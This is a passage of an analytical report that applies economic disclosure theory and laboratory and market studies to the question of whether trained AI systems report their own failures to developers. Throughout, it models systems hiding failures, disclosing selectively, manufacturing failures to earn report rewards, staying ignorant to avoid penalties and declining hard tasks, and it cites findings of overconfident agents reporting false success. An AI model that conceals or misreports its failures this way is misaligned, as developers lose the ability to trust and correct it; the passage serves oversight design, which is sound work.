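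The formula also assumes that the investigator can prove the owner had a report. Frenkel and colleagues consider a weaker sanction, a loss of reputation when the analyst publishes something the manager did not disclose. The loss grows with investors' suspicion that the manager was hiding it. This sanction increases disclosure but never makes it complete, because if every informed manager disclosed, investors would have no reason to suspect the silent ones and the sanction would disappear. A developer that finds an unreported failure often has the same uncertainty as the investors, because the failure does not prove that the system knew about it.

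Penalties can even increase hiding, depending on who receives the money. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studied sellers who must pay the buyer damages, in proportion to the overpayment, if they are found after the sale to have withheld an estimate of the asset's value. Sellers disclose less when the damages are higher or when withholding is detected more often.

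Damages make silence more attractive to the seller, because a buyer who expects compensation for hidden bad news will pay more for an asset whose seller is silent. As long as the expected damages are smaller than the overpayment, the seller still gains by hiding any value below the price after silence. In the house example, if buyers recover their whole overpayment in half of the cases of hiding, the cutoff rises to 0.299, the same as with the unpunished search. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, an earlier version of the paper, describes one benefit of liability. Sellers who face higher damages invest more in the asset before selling it, since a better asset is less likely to give them bad news to hide.

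Reducing a system's training reward does not compensate the developer, so training penalties alone should not produce this effect. A similar effect could arise if a developer can withdraw a system with little loss after discovering a hidden failure. Deploying silent systems is then less risky, so the developer can do it more readily, which gives a system more reason to stay silent.

The threat of lawsuits can also suppress good news. According to *No news is good news* (2016), litigation risk leads managers to publish bad news early, so investors treat silence as a favorable sign. Managers who would have to pay to disclose good news then do so only when the market severely undervalues the company.

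### Rewards for disclosure

The developer could instead reward disclosure. If every owner who shows a report receives 0.5, the owner of a worthless house does as well by showing her report as by pretending to have none, so every owner with a report shows it. A smaller reward of 0.2 lowers the cutoff to 0.093 and the share of houses with a hidden report to 8.4 percent. Unlike a penalty that works, a reward has to be paid every time an owner shows a report.

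Rewards are harder to use when the evidence is bad news about the sender. Take the three systems with 0, 1 or 2 failures, whose payoff is the developer's estimate of their quality, and suppose the developer adds a reward r for each failure reported. If all three report everything, they receive 2, 1 + r and 2r. The system with two failures could also report nothing and receive 2, so r has to be at least 1 for it to report both. But when r is 1, all three systems receive the same payoff, and when r is larger, the worst system receives the most.

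No other reward schedule avoids this problem. A system with more failures can imitate one with fewer, so a developer with no other source of information can get the worse system to report everything only by rewarding it at least as much as the better one. A reward large enough to get every failure reported therefore removes any incentive to have fewer failures.

Checks can restore that incentive. Suppose the developer discovers hidden failures half the time, and when it does, it corrects its estimate and subtracts 2 from the system's payoff. The system with two failures then gets 0 on average whether it reports both failures or neither. The system with one failure gets 1 by reporting it and averages 0.5 by hiding it. The systems with zero, one and two failures can then all report honestly and receive 2, 1 and 0, so a system again does better by having fewer failures.

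A fixed reward per report also affects which failures a system reports. Suppose the system loses 1 when the developer trains away a trivial failure and 5 for a serious one. With a reward of 2 per report, it reports only trivial failures. With a reward of 6, it reports both kinds, but it also has an incentive to acquire new failures, because it gains 5 by acquiring a trivial one and reporting it. If the developer could grade failures reliably, a larger reward for serious ones would get them reported too, but the system could still gain by acquiring failures to report.

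### Choosing what to verify

Developers often have time to verify only part of what a system tells them. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who hears claims about two aspects of a case and can check at most one. The listener fixes a rule in advance for which aspect to check and when to accept. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006), the speaker instead chooses what to present, and the listener's rule specifies only what counts as persuasive.

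*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) turned both models into a game that shows how such rules work. For example, a job candidate might have two skills, each scored from 1 to 9, with all 81 combinations equally likely. The employer wants to hire the candidate if the scores add up to at least 11, which is true of 36 combinations. With no evidence, the employer does best by rejecting everyone and is wrong in those 36 cases.

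Suppose the employer hires anyone who can demonstrate a score of at least 7. This rule hires 12 unqualified combinations and rejects 3 qualified ones, so it is wrong in only 15 cases. The employer can get the same result by choosing which score to verify. It asks for both scores, checks the higher claim, and hires if that claim is true, the score is at least 7, and the claimed total is at least 11. A candidate with scores of 7 and 1 can still get through by claiming 7 and 4. Claiming 7 and 9 would fail because the employer would check the 9.

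The employer has no reason to break the first rule after seeing the evidence. If candidates show their better skill, 7 of the 13 combinations whose better score is 7 are qualified, so the employer should hire. Only 3 of the 11 combinations whose better score is 6 are qualified, so the employer should reject. As Burdea and colleagues explain, Glazer and Rubinstein proved for both models that the listener can get the best rule's payoff in an equilibrium without commitment. Rappoport's result about the receiver's best equilibrium implies the same for disclosure games more generally.

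A commitment can still help the receiver by ruling out worse equilibria. For example, when the average system is good enough to ship, a developer that could commit to rejecting any system that discloses nothing would avoid the equilibrium in which no system proves its quality.

The receiver is also safer if she chooses what to verify. If the sender chooses, one equilibrium leaves her no better off than with no evidence. Every equilibrium is better for her than that no-evidence case when she chooses, because she can always ignore the claims and check an aspect at random. In the experiment, however, receivers earned about the same whoever chose. For a developer, the theory favors asking a system for many specific claims about its work and picking which ones to reproduce, instead of letting the system pick.

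### Promising how to use the information

Commitment is worth more when the receiver would use a disclosure against the sender. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war. The first country does not know how strong the second's army is. If the second country proved its strength, the two might agree on how to divide the disputed territory. But the inspectors who confirmed its strength would also learn which of two sites is its weak point, and the first country would then attack that site. Without the inspection, the first country would not risk attacking either site, because it would lose more by choosing the wrong one than it would gain by choosing the right one. The second country therefore refuses inspection even though it could prove its strength, and war can follow.

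DiGiovanni and Clifton study a solution in which a player discloses information only to a counterpart that has bound itself to an acceptable response. In their model, each player submits a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other player's device before deciding what to reveal and how to act. The device reveals its player's information if the other device would cooperate. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other player. The devices must be designed so that they don't each wait for the other to go first. With suitable devices, the players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure while the others were punishing it, including efficient outcomes that they can't reach when they can only reveal information unconditionally.

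A trained system whose reports lead to retraining is in a position like the strong country's. Suppose the system gains 3 from reporting a failure, perhaps because the developer then trusts it with more work. A narrow fix would lower the system's payoff by 1, while broad retraining would lower it by 6 because it would change other behaviors too. The developer gains 8 from the narrow fix and 9 from broad retraining, so once it has the report, it prefers to retrain broadly. A system that anticipates this expects a net loss of 3 and reports nothing, so the developer gains nothing. If the developer could bind itself to the narrow fix, the system would report and gain 2, and the developer would gain 8.

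Such a promise is hard to make credible because the developer controls the system's weights and can change its policy after hearing the report. A promise in a prompt also looks the same to the system whether or not the developer intends to keep it. DiGiovanni and Clifton say their model assumes more transparency and commitment than current systems can achieve, and they present their results as an upper limit on cooperation. The promise would have no effect on a system whose tendency to report is fixed. And if the failure has a broad cause, keeping the promise leaves that cause in place.

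Separating the pieces of information may be easier than making a promise. The strong country would not need a promise if it could prove its strength without revealing the weak point. Similarly, a developer could let a system submit a failing input without also handing over material that would justify broader changes.

In other situations, the sender's side needs a commitment. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, describe a well-meaning AI system that knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can publicly prove which. The two cases are equally likely, and an attacker chooses how to act. The table gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

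| Defender | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker does not know the defender's strength and chooses a minor attack, so the defender gets 2. With the AI, the attacker expects to be told when the defender is strong, because this prevents an attack. The attacker therefore takes silence to mean that the defender is weak, and launches a major attack. This unraveling lowers the defender's average payoff to (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5, even though the AI always acts in the defender's interest.

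Mattsson and colleagues show that private advice can do similar damage. In their example, an AI tells only the defender the state of the world, but the attacker knows it will do so and changes his action, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2. In both games, the defender would avoid the loss if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing. The propositions establish that such games exist but not how common they are.

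### Adding a rival sender

Courts and newspapers often rely on each side to reveal what the other would prefer to hide. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) showed that competition between informed parties with sufficiently opposed interests can reveal the truth even to an unsophisticated decision-maker, because whatever the truth is, one of the parties wants it known.

In the house example, much depends on the second sender's interests and evidence. In the table, every sender has a report with probability 0.9. The skeptical buyer reasons correctly about silence, and the credulous buyer pays 0.5 whenever nobody shows a report.

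| Second sender | Skeptical buyer's price after silence | Skeptical buyer's average squared error | Credulous buyer's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 0.019 | 0.046 |
| Wants a high price and has a report exactly when the owner does | 0.240 | 0.019 | 0.046 |
| Wants a high price and obtains reports independently | 0.091 | 0.003 | 0.042 |
| Wants a low price | 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

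A second sender with the same interests adds nothing if it has the same evidence. If it obtains evidence independently, it helps the skeptical buyer a great deal, because at least one sender then probably has a report. It hardly helps the credulous buyer, who does not infer a low value from their silence. A sender with opposed interests helps both buyers, because the owner shows reports of values above 0.5 and the rival shows reports of values below 0.5.

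A second copy of a trained system may add nothing as a second sender. It has the same weights, so it probably notices and misses the same failures, and probably shares any tendency to leave failures unreported. A developer can instruct the copy to find fault with the original, but that does not guarantee it will act as an opponent. A separately trained system rewarded for finding failures seems closer to a real rival.

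A real rival could also help a system without failures, which cannot prove its own quality. A rival that wanted a low estimate would show any failures it knew of, so its silence raises the developer's estimate. With the three systems above, if the rival always knows every failure, the estimate after silence is 2, the correct value for a perfect system. If the rival knows the failures only half the time, the estimate is 1.25, compared with 1 without a rival.

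### How cross-examination can backfire

A rival can also attack the sender's credibility without producing evidence of its own. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a trial in which a plaintiff and a defendant each spend effort searching for evidence. There may be only one piece of evidence, which is right 70 percent of the time in their numerical example, or there may also be a second piece that settles the case. When the plaintiff shows only the first piece, the judge cannot tell whether the plaintiff is hiding the second. The defendant's lawyer can cross-examine the plaintiff to make it look as if he is.

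The lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail the questioning as often as possible, whether or not he is hiding anything. So she makes it as harsh as she can while a failure still persuades the judge to rule against him. The questioning then replaces some wrong decisions for the plaintiff with an equal number of wrong decisions for the defendant. It also makes both sides search less for evidence, because the plaintiff is less likely to win with what he finds and the defendant can rely on the questioning instead.

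| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Plaintiffs hiding evidence who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination, then questions from the plaintiff's own lawyer | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |

The plaintiff's own lawyer can ask further questions that restore a truthful witness's credibility, so the cross-examiner has to use a test whose result will hold up after those questions. Fluet and Lanzi find that the judge then learns as much from the questioning as if she had conducted it herself, but the plaintiff still searches less than he would without questioning. In a second numerical example, where the available questions more easily make honest witnesses look dishonest, accuracy is 76.8 percent without questioning, 71.7 percent with cross-examination alone, and 76.0 percent with both lawyers'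 questions.

A developer could create the same problem by rewarding a second system for making the first look deceptive, because the second system would gain from accusing honest systems as well as dishonest ones. Rewarding it only for failures that the developer can reproduce would remove much of the incentive to accuse honest systems. When the developer can't reproduce a failure, it could do the questioning itself or let another system answer the accusation.

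### Why a sender may prefer not to know

Requiring senders to disclose what they know can lead them to learn less. Fluet and Lanzi trace this trade-off to several earlier papers, including Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and Shavell (1994). Suppose no homeowner has an inspection report yet, an inspection costs 0.1, and the buyer cannot see whether an owner has ordered one. If the law requires owners to show every report, and they obey, an owner without a report gets 0.5. An inspected house also sells for 0.5 on average, so an owner who orders an inspection is on average 0.1 worse off. Owners therefore don't order inspections, and the buyer learns nothing.

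If disclosure is voluntary, an owner can order an inspection and hide a bad result. When the price after silence is 0.5, this brings her 0.625 on average, or 0.525 after paying for the inspection. The right to hide results therefore leads owners to order inspections, which makes the buyer more suspicious of silence and lowers the price of uninspected houses. In equilibrium, every owner orders an inspection and unraveling makes them all show the results. The buyer learns everything, while each owner nets 0.4 on average, less than under the compulsory rule.

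Enforcement has the same side effect. Dahm, González and Porteiro model an agency that investigates whether companies have withheld information and fines those that have. In their model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also makes companies search for less information, so the agency has to balance the two effects.

If the developer penalizes a trained system for failures that it knew about and did not report, the system can avoid the penalty by reporting more, but also by checking its work less carefully or showing fewer signs that it recognized a failure. Training could favor any of these without the system intending it. Penalizing every unreported failure the developer finds, whether or not the system knew about it, would remove the advantage of ignorance. But it would also penalize the system for failures it could not have recognized, and it could encourage the system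 to report many doubtful cases. The developer could reduce this over-reporting by requiring the system to search for failures and judging the search separately from what it finds.

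## Laboratory and market studies of people facing silent or selective senders

To be skeptical of silence, a receiver has to work out what the sender would have done with different evidence. Economists have tested how well people do this in the laboratory. In most of their experiments, the sender can prove the truth for free and cannot lie, which removes most other reasons for information to stay hidden. The participants are mainly students and the senders are people, so the results are better evidence of how a developer's staff might interpret silence than of how a trained system would behave.

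### Secret numbers from 1 to 5

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests a game much like the earlier example of five sellers. A computer draws a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and shows it to the sender, who can report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guesses the number, in steps of one half. The receiver earns more for a more accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one. In theory, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 after silence.

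In the 2018 revision of their working paper, Jin and colleagues describe sessions with 324 participants, who each played 45 rounds with randomly changing partners. One group kept the same roles and received no feedback. A second group also received no feedback but switched roles at random. A third switched roles and learned the secret number after every round.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
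|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Receivers were skeptical of silence, but not enough. If they had learned nothing from it, they would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers. Without feedback, they guessed about 2.25 when the hidden numbers averaged about 1.75. Senders who hid their 2s were therefore responding sensibly to these receivers, because they could expect a slightly lower guess, about 2, if they reported the number.

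Low stakes do not explain the error. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten for one extra decision, receivers still fell 9 percent short of the best payoff they could have expected, which was not significantly different from the earlier 10.5 percent. The pattern also held with more possible numbers. When secret numbers ranged from 1 to 10, the hidden ones averaged 2.6, but receivers guessed 3.4 on average.

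After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked participants what they thought the other side had done. Senders in the fixed-role group believed receivers guessed 2.27 on average after silence, which was almost exactly right. Receivers in the same group believed senders reported a 2 only 27 percent of the time, when the true figure was 42 percent. They also underestimated how often senders reported a 3. A receiver who thinks senders often hide 3s will think a hidden number could easily be a 3. The researchers did not pay participants for accurate answers to these questions, but the answers were strongly related to how people had played.

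Experience as a sender did not make people better receivers. After silence, people who switched roles guessed 2.28 on average, compared with 2.24 for those who always played the receiver. This casts some doubt on whether a developer can help its staff interpret a system's silence by asking what they would hide in its place. They might answer correctly and still misread an empty report. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is harder because it requires hypothetical thinking.

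They also estimated how naive each receiver was, where a fully naive receiver treats silence as uninformative. Most estimates were close to either extreme, so the average error combines people who reasoned well with people who largely ignored the silence. What a company concludes from an empty report may therefore depend on who reads it.

The game is a reasonable model of a system that can hand over test scores or logs, but not of one that can report only failing inputs.

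### Learning from feedback

Receivers who learned the secret number after each round eventually stopped overestimating hidden numbers. The next table compares the two groups that switched roles.

| Rounds | Hidden number, no feedback | Guess, no feedback | Hidden number, with feedback | Guess, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 1.88 | 2.46 | 1.90 | 2.19 |
| 16–30 | 1.83 | 2.25 | 1.62 | 1.90 |
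| 31–45 | 1.67 | 2.09 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

In the last 15 rounds, receivers without feedback still guessed 0.42 too high, while those with feedback guessed only 0.03 too high. After overestimating a hidden number, people who learned of their mistake lowered their next guess by much more than those who did not.

The effect on senders was smaller. In the last five rounds with feedback, they reported all of the 3s and 67 percent of the 2s, compared with 85 and 62 percent without feedback. Each figure is based on only 36 to 75 cases.

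Learning how senders behaved in general did not improve people's guesses. After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed both groups how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, then ran five more rounds. The average guess after silence went from 2.13 to 2.17 in the group without feedback and from 1.43 to 1.61 in the group with feedback. Neither change was statistically significant. Staff at a developer might likewise learn how often systems conceal failures without getting better at interpreting a particular silence. Instead of relying on intuition, they could put those rates into an explicit calculation, like the ones for the Dye model.

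The feedback that worked was exact and came immediately after each guess. A developer can get feedback like this about failures that a system shows, because the developer can reproduce them. It learns about a failure that the system never showed only from another source, such as a customer's complaint or a different kind of test. This may take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the system. Conspicuous failures are also more likely to be discovered this way than subtle ones.

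To a developer, a hidden failure that never comes to light looks the same as no failure. A developer that trusts silence too much could therefore become more confident with each release. Jin and colleagues similarly note that buyers find out quickly whether a cereal is crunchy, but not how much fat is in a salad dressing or whether a restaurant's kitchen is clean.

A developer could create some of the missing feedback itself. One team could train known failures into a test system, and a second team could estimate from the system's reports how many failures it had. The first team would then reveal the answer, and the teams would repeat the exercise with other systems. The experiment suggests that this could improve the second team's judgment, but what it learned might not apply to failures that nobody planted. According to Jin and colleagues, Li and Schipper (2018) found that participants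 in a disclosure game had trouble applying what they had learned with one set of possible numbers to another set.

### When one item is shown and another is missing

Silence might be easier to interpret when it appears next to a disclosure. A receiver who sees a 4 beside a blank has a strong hint that the missing number is lower. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested this with 120 students, who played 50 rounds without feedback. Half played a game with one secret number, much like that of Jin and colleagues. The other half played a game in which the sender had two independent numbers and could report both, one or neither. The receiver then guessed both numbers.

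When senders had two numbers, the share of 1s and 2s that they reported rose from 16.5 to 33.4 percent, while their reporting of higher numbers barely changed. They reported just one of the two numbers in 37 percent of rounds, and in 87 percent of those rounds the hidden number was no higher than the one they showed.

Receivers did not become more skeptical when the game went from one number to two. Their average guess for a hidden number rose from 2.25 to 2.58, while the disclosure rates imply that the actual average rose only from about 1.8 to 1.9. Their overestimate therefore grew from roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

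The senders had expected the opposite. When Farina and Leccese paid participants for accurate predictions, senders predicted that receivers would guess 1.97 on average if both numbers were hidden, and 1.75 for a hidden number if the other was reported. They disclosed more because they expected a suspicion that the receivers did not have, and without feedback they could not learn that they were wrong.

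This suggests that a better reporting form may not be enough for a developer. A form with a separate line for each kind of failure would make omissions visible, but readers might still fail to draw the right conclusion from a blank line. The form might still lead a human sender to disclose more, but it would lead a trained system to do so only if the system anticipated the reader's suspicion or its training had rewarded filling in the lines.

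Competition can increase disclosure without making anyone more skeptical. Farina and Leccese describe an experiment by Sheth (2021) in which a receiver saw the choices of two senders and then decided which one to interact with more often. Senders concealed less than in a game with one sender. They expected to lose business to a rival who disclosed, though they did not expect receivers to think worse of hidden numbers. A developer could try to imitate this by giving more work to whichever of two systems reports more failures, but this would often favor the worse system.

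### When the skeptical conclusion is unwelcome

In the experiments above, receivers were paid to guess the secret number correctly and had no reason to prefer one number to another. But a developer would like its system to be sound. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) studied whether people are less skeptical when skepticism leads to a conclusion they would rather not believe.

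The receivers in their experiment first took an intelligence test. In some versions of the game, the secret was how the receiver ranked against other people on the test. In others, it was a rank with no particular meaning. The sender could name the exact rank or give a range that included it. Suppose the sender earns more when the receiver guesses a better rank. If the sender says "between second and fourth", a skeptical receiver should conclude that the rank is fourth, since the sender would otherwise have named a better one.

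Hagenbach and Saucet also reversed the sender's incentive, so that the sender earned more when the receiver guessed a poor rank. The skeptical reading of "between second and fourth" is then second, which is good news when the rank is the receiver's own. They combined the two kinds of rank with the two incentives to compare the same inference when it was welcome, unwelcome or neutral. They recorded 2,000 games and gave participants no feedback.

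Receivers were significantly less skeptical when skepticism implied that they had done badly in the test than when the rank meant nothing. The worse the news implied by a message, the less often they drew the skeptical conclusion. When skepticism implied that they had done well, they were about as skeptical as when the rank meant nothing. They could therefore apply the reasoning to their own test results, but did so less often when they disliked the conclusion. This bias persisted even though a correct guess paid the same in every version.

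To test whether receivers lacked skepticism because they held on to a high opinion of themselves, the researchers asked them beforehand how well they thought they had done. Their confidence did not explain the lack of skepticism. Receivers who scored higher on the intelligence test were more skeptical in general.

An engineer who has spent months on a system has a similar reason to take an empty failure report to mean that there were no failures, since doubting it may mean delay and more work. But the experiment measured concern for self-image, and a company's commercial interest could have a different effect. A company also has some reason to be suspicious, because it loses if it releases a faulty system. Still, a developer could ask people with no stake in the release to interpret the test results, which would cost little compared with many other safeguards.

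### When the sender may have nothing to show

In the experiments described so far, receivers knew that every silent sender was hiding something. King and Wallin (1991) and Dickhaut, Ledyard, Mukherji and colleagues (2003) tested markets in which the seller of an asset might not know its quality, as in the Dye model. Hagenbach and Saucet report that in both studies unraveling failed more often when the seller was less likely to have information. Farina and Leccese describe the results as broadly in line with the theory.

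This agreement supports the model, but several buyers competed for each asset in an auction, so it does not show that individuals reason as the model assumes. Jin and colleagues point out that auctions leave room for other biases to affect disclosure. Developers usually judge a system without rival bidders to correct their mistakes.

Senders can also prevent unraveling even when the receiver is not naive. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) had a computer play the receiver with a fixed strategy that ruled out naivety. Participants played workers deciding whether to reveal their productivity, and they still disclosed less than theory predicts. Since people do not always respond to a correctly skeptical receiver by disclosing, it would be unwise to assume that a trained system will.

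### Selecting from a larger pool

Farina and colleagues tested the N and K model with the source and grades from the earlier example. The sender, who knew whether the source was good, chose which items to show, and the receiver estimated the probability that the source was good. The sender earned more when the estimate was higher, and the receiver earned more when it was more accurate.

The 414 participants were students at Columbia University and New York University. Each played 30 rounds in the same role, with the same N and K. The results below come from the last 15 rounds, when participants had some experience. An A counts as 4 points, and a D or an empty slot counts as 1. The last column shows how much higher the receivers' answers were than the best answer, based on how senders actually behaved.

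| Items shown at most (K) | Items held (N) | Share of slots filled | Average grade | Average grade predicted by theory | Excess optimism (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 2.31 | 2.57 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 3.63 | 3.83 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 3.61 | 4.00 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 2.27 | 2.52 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 3.24 | 3.52 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 3.54 | 3.98 | 12.1 |

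When senders could show everything they held (N = K), they left about a third of the slots empty. When they held more than they could show, they filled almost all the slots with good grades, whereas items picked at random would have averaged 2.50. A developer that looked only for missing reports would therefore have noticed a problem when N equaled K, but almost nothing wrong when N was 50.

Receivers partly allowed for selection. When they saw a single A, they put the probability of a good source at 82 percent on average if the sender held one item and 64 percent if the sender held 50. This adjustment was too small. They overestimated the source in all six versions, although the result for three items from a pool of ten was only weakly significant.

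### Why selection did more damage than silence

Farina and colleagues conclude that selection distorts receivers' judgments more than concealment does, mainly because selection happens more often. The errors were broadly similar in size. When receivers saw nothing, they overestimated the source by 9.9 points if K and N were both 1, and by 14.6 points if both were 3. When they saw a full set of items from a larger pool, they overestimated it by 4.7 to 11.6 points.

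With one item and one slot, however, receivers saw an empty message in only 34 percent of cases, so the error of 9.9 points averages out to about 3.4 points over all cases. With ten items and one slot, senders almost always showed an item, so the error of 11.6 points applied to nearly every case.

The difference is less obvious for three items from a pool of ten, where the average error was about the same as with a pool of three. Larger pools produce more high grades, and receivers tend to make smaller errors about high grades, which can hide the effect of selection. When Farina and colleagues compared messages with the same average grade, receivers' errors were 6 to 15 points larger with the bigger pools.

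The experimenters told everyone the values of N and K, which developers often don't know, so mistaken beliefs about the size of the pool could not explain the results. A developer who underestimates the pool could make another error in addition to the one Farina and colleagues measured, although they did not test how people behave when N is unknown.

After every round, the receivers also learned whether the source was good and which items the sender had held, yet they were still too optimistic in the second half of the session. Feedback did help in the secret-number experiment, probably because it was much easier to use there. Someone who guesses 2.5 and learns that the number was 1 knows that the guess was too high, but someone who puts the chance of a good source at 64 percent and learns that it was bad may have made a mistake or just had bad luck. Field reports on whether a deployed system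 worked well are probably closer to this second kind of feedback.

### Senders who avoid misleading people

Most senders in the experiment selected their best items whether the source was good or bad. Farina and colleagues also found a minority they call *deception averse*. These people showed their best items when the source was good, but when it was bad they held back high grades and often showed their worst. With three slots, they made up 9 percent of senders when the pool had ten items and 17 percent when it had 50. With the pool of 50, they averaged 51 points per round, compared with 65 for senders who followed the selective strategy.

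Because of them, messages contained more information than the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues measured this by the correlation between the truth and the answer of an ideal receiver who knew how senders behaved. With one slot and a pool of 50, the correlation was 0.38, compared with a predicted 0.06. With three slots, it was 0.39, compared with a predicted 0.22. Actual receivers made poor use of this extra information. The correlation between their answers and the truth was only 0.23 with one slot and 0.15 with three.

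The same minority complicates the case for compulsory disclosure. With one item and one slot, a deception-averse sender may hide an A that came from a bad source because showing it would mislead the receiver. A rule that every sender must show the item would force that sender to reveal it. Farina and colleagues simulated such a rule. The correlation stayed at 0.32 when receivers responded to each message as before, and rose to 0.34 when they responded correctly on average.

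A developer has no comparable reason to expect that some fraction of its reports will come from a sender that tries to avoid misleading people. The reports may come from many copies of a single system, which could all share this tendency or all lack it. Finding out whether training produces the tendency requires experiments on the systems themselves.

### Evidence from markets

Sellers in real markets also leave out information they could provide. Jin and Leslie (2003) studied restaurant hygiene grades, and Mathios (2000) studied nutrition labels on salad dressings. Farina and colleagues cite both as evidence that sellers conceal more than the theory predicts. Jin and colleagues write that many restaurants did not post their grades unless they had to, and that many foods carried no nutritional information until the law required it.

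This could happen even if buyers interpret silence correctly. In their review of research on quality disclosure, Dranove and Jin (2010) point out that disclosure may cost something and that sellers may not know the quality of their own products. Both explanations seem weaker for a restaurant that has already received its grade and only has to put a card on the door. Even then, diners may not notice that a card is missing, which is different from noticing and drawing the wrong conclusion. These explanations are easier to separate in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides what the receiver sees and what disclosure costs.

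Film distributors sometimes do not let critics see a film until it opens. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, found that distributors do this with lower-quality films, and their data suggest that moviegoers do not fully infer low quality from the missing reviews. Moviegoers can learn how good a film was by watching it, but by then they have paid, and the next unreviewed film is a different one. Developers face a similar difficulty when they eventually discover one system's hidden failures but each new system is different.

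Markets also contain many examples of selective disclosure. Jin and colleagues note that many universities publicized only the rankings in which they did well, and Farina and colleagues cite Koehler and Mercer (2009), who showed that mutual fund companies advertise their better-performing funds. A careful applicant or investor can often look up the omitted rankings and funds, but a developer generally has no public record of the failures that its system did not report.

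Experience can nevertheless make markets more open. Farina and Leccese cite a study of the American streetcar industry in the 1890s (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020), which found that learning increased disclosure. This fits the laboratory evidence on feedback, but a market has many firms to compare, so a developer with only a few systems may learn much less from experience.

Compulsory disclosure can also change what senders do before there is anything to disclose. Farina and colleagues mention a study by Dranove and colleagues (2003), which found that public report cards on heart surgery led providers to avoid high-risk patients, and that outcomes for sicker patients became worse. A developer that judged a system by how many failures it had might cause a similar problem if the system could decline difficult tasks. The number of failures would drop because the system attempted less,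 and the developer could mistake this for an improvement.

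## Experiments on whether language models know their own failures

In the laboratory games, a computer always showed the sender the secret number, but nobody gives a trained system a list of its failures. If the system cannot recognize them, the chance p that the sender holds evidence is low, no matter how much the system would gain by hiding them.

Researchers have tested three abilities that are relevant to p: predicting whether an answer will be right, describing a tendency acquired in training, and recognizing afterward that an action broke an instruction. A system can have one of these abilities without the others.

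### The comparison with an outside predictor

Suppose a model correctly predicts that it will get a twelve-digit multiplication wrong. Anyone familiar with language models could have predicted that too. The model is better informed than its developer only if it predicts its own behavior better than an outsider who has the same records of that behavior. Otherwise, the developer could learn as much by testing the model and studying the results.

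*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this research to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. That result did not show whether an outsider could predict this as well. *Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on records of its own behavior with other models trained on the same records. The first model predicted its own behavior better than the others did, which suggested that it had some private information. Later tests have mostly found a smaller advantage or none.

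### Predicting whether an answer will be right

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chances on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most gave higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they could not. In a second experiment, experience of failure helped only a little. Each model received nine job offers in a row and saw the result of every job it accepted. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them, but at the ninth offer every model still predicted a success rate above 50 percent.

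Models do not reliably judge finished work any better. Kaddour and colleagues had three models write patches for 100 difficult software problems, then asked a second copy of the same model how likely each patch was to be correct. The last column of the table gives the chance that the copy rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one, which would be 0.5 if the copy were guessing.

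| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Chance of rating a working patch higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

With only 100 tasks, the scores for GPT and Claude are statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Newer models have replaced all three and may do better.

A developer might ask a system to report every patch that it considers less than 70 percent likely to work. In this experiment, the reviewing models rated 72 percent of failing patches at least 70 percent likely to work, so even an honest system would have reported only 28 percent of its failures.

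Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced that 72 percent to 45 percent. But the new prompt lowered GPT's ratings of working and failing patches by about the same amount (0.11 and 0.12), so GPT became more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Gemini's and Claude's ratings fell more for failing patches than for working ones (0.18 against 0.05 for Gemini, 0.16 against 0.08 for Claude), but neither difference was statistically significant.

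Agents may be overconfident partly because of the feedback they receive while they work. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), agents operating business software almost always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded. The software returned an error message for a badly formed request, but not for a poor decision or a breach of company policy. A developer should expect an agent not to report mistakes of the second kind if the agent never noticed them.

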